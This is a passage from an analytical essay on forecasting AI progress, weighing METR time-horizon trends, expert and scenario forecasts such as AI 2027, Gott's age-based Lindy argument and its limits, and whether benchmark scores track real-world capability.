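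Progress on METR's tasks did not slow. Between February and November 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose more than fivefold. Epoch AI's index shows faster growth starting in 2024, about seven months before the post appeared.

Sutskever's narrower claim may still have been right. Epoch AI found that reasoning models followed a separate, steeper trend, as one would expect if pre-training had become less productive and another method had taken over.

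"Diminishing returns" is also weaker evidence of a plateau than it sounds. Under an ordinary scaling law, each doubling of computing power reduces loss by less than the one before. Returns had therefore been diminishing since researchers began fitting these laws, including in the years when models improved fastest.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects similar mistakes from other fields. The *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted that the annual growth in solar power would soon level off, and the UN repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would flatten out. Solar kept growing and birth rates in many countries kept falling, although South Korea's may have flattened recently. The essay counts Ge and colleagues' S-curve among these mistakes.

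These examples show that people can call a plateau years too early, but not how often they do, because the examples were selected for being wrong. A similar selection of trends that people extended too far would include the one in *AI and Compute*. The essay also describes a plateau that did arrive. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to ramjets, each replacing the last as it reached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. New methods can keep a trend going after the old ones reach their limits, but only if someone finds and pays for them in time.

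### Panels and scenarios

Forecasts that combine many considerations have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert it surveyed is substantially underestimating progress.

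Experts who underestimated benchmark scores could still be right about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's median expert expected it in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and benchmarks may miss what makes many of these jobs hard. But the benchmark results are a reason to give the experts' later dates less weight.

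The AI Futures Project overestimated the pace of AI progress in AI 2027, its scenario from April 2025. When the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that real progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and it later raised the figure to about 75%. If that ratio stays constant, an event predicted for April 2027, two years after publication, would instead happen about 37 months after publication at 65% (May 2028) or 32 months at 75% (December 2027).

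The project graded its own predictions, and the result depends on which ones it counted and how it weighted them. The scenario also assumes that progress speeds up as AI takes over more research, so a ratio measured in the first year may not hold later. Still, a published grade that counts against the forecaster is more informative than most of what the field has produced.

Progress in 2025 was faster than METR's long-run trend but slower than the AI Futures Project's scenario, two forecasts published within a few weeks of each other. The general expectation of rapid growth was correct, but not every forecast that shared it was accurate.

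### The argument from a trend's age

If nobody understands what drives a trend, its age may be the only evidence of how much longer it will last. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends what it calls Lindy's Law: expect a process to continue for about as long as it already has. For a trend of age T, the chance that it lasts at least a further t is

P = T/(T + t).

This equals one half when t = T, so the median remaining life is T. The essay dates the current era of AI to 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The essay describes the expected remaining life as an average, but it should be called a median, because a few trends would last so long under this formula that the average is infinite.

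The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the argument in 1993. Suppose someone comes across a trend at a random moment in its life, when it has already lasted for a time T. If its total lifetime is L, the fraction that has passed, T/L, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend lasts at least t longer if L is at least T + t. This is the same as T/L being at most T/(T + t), which has probability T/(T + t).

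Gott liked to illustrate the argument with the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. The formula gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

The derivation leaves out an assumption about how long such things usually last. Once we know T, Bayes' theorem gives Gott's formula only if we started out thinking that a lifetime of 1 to 2 years was as likely as one of 10 to 20 or 100 to 200. This assumes complete ignorance of the timescale, which is rare. The physicist Carlton Caves gave the example of a ten-year-old dog. We know roughly how long dogs live, so we would not give it an even chance of reaching twenty.

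Analysts publish an AI trend once it has enough points to look convincing, and readers pay attention when the latest result is striking, so people don't usually come across these trends at random moments. METR's record starts in 2019 because GPT-2 was the oldest model it measured, so the underlying growth may not have begun that year.

The answer also changes with the choice of trend:

| Trend | Start | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
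|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in time horizons | 2024 | 2 years | 50% |
| Growth in time horizons since GPT-2 | 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Progress in deep learning since AlexNet | 2012 | 14 years | 13% |

These figures are compatible, because the recent fast pace could end while slower growth continued. But anyone who quotes 22% for "AI progress" needs to specify which trend would end. A correct prediction that a trend will end soon also does not imply a plateau, because a trend can end by speeding up, as the 207-day doubling arguably did in 2024 when horizons began to grow faster.

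When a trend is approaching a known limit, its risk of ending can rise each year, whereas the formula assumes that the risk falls as the trend ages. In May 2018, the computing trend in *AI and Compute* was about six years old, and the formula gave it a 75% chance of lasting two more years. But every further year at that pace would have multiplied the cost by eight, making the next year harder to fund. The trend didn't last those two years, but this doesn't refute the formula, which gave that outcome a 25% chance. A fair test would need many trends, chosen without knowing how they ended.

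If companies have already paid for several years of new data centres, a trend is less likely to end next year than the age formula implies, and the risk rises once that money runs out. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of ending is 5% in each of the next two years and 30% a year after that. The trend then has a 90% chance of lasting two years and a 31% chance of lasting five. For a trend that has already lasted seven years, the age formula gives 78% and 58%, so here it is too pessimistic about the next two years and too optimistic about the next five.

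The essay concludes that people who expect AI to level off before some worrying point must either explain their model of progress or accept the default forecast based on the trend's age. That is fair, but people who expect the trend to continue must do the same. Under that default, a seven-year trend has only an even chance of lasting until 2033.

### Whether any line tracks what people care about

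A forecast can be right about a measure without showing what an AI will be able to do. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this objection. It accepts that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. But it argues that nobody could have predicted from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, how well a model with a given score would play chess. It also says that nobody knows what score on any chart would correspond to an AI that could kill everyone.

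METR designed the time horizon partly to answer this sort of complaint, since an hour of human work means more to most people than a perplexity score. But the horizon is still an incomplete guide to practical usefulness. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real payments, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. In a note for METR, one of the METR paper's main authors says he doesn't know why the correlation is missing. He also points out that doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can take over, because a model that fails half as often may fail in more complicated ways.

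Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally hard for the models. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so Fithian concludes that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The meaning of the measure becomes less clear as tasks get longer. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project alone, or only with regular feedback from a manager. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with people, so results on them don't show which is true. Planned Obsolescence adds that people can split most very long projects into parts. If AI agents could do 80-hour tasks reliably and divide the work well, they might be able to make progress on projects of any size, and a two-week horizon could matter as much as one of several years. But dividing up a six-month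 project might itself take two months.

AI benchmark trends can be a poor guide to changes in the software market. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, asked whether companies are replacing purchased software with tools they build using AI agents. METR's horizons had doubled about every 129 days since 2023, yet purchased software's share of US investment still rose. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed, but the survey did not measure how much spending this displaced. Malo and colleagues think the effect could appear in individual purchases before market totals. They describe their projections as an extrapolation, not a forecast that customers will switch.

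The objection is strongest against forecasts of a particular capability that nobody has yet linked to a measure. It is weaker when researchers can check the link on existing models, as METR did when it compared models' success on real software issues with how long contractors took to fix them. The objection also limits claims of a slowdown, because a flat score doesn't show that a dangerous ability is still far away if nobody knows which score corresponds to that ability.
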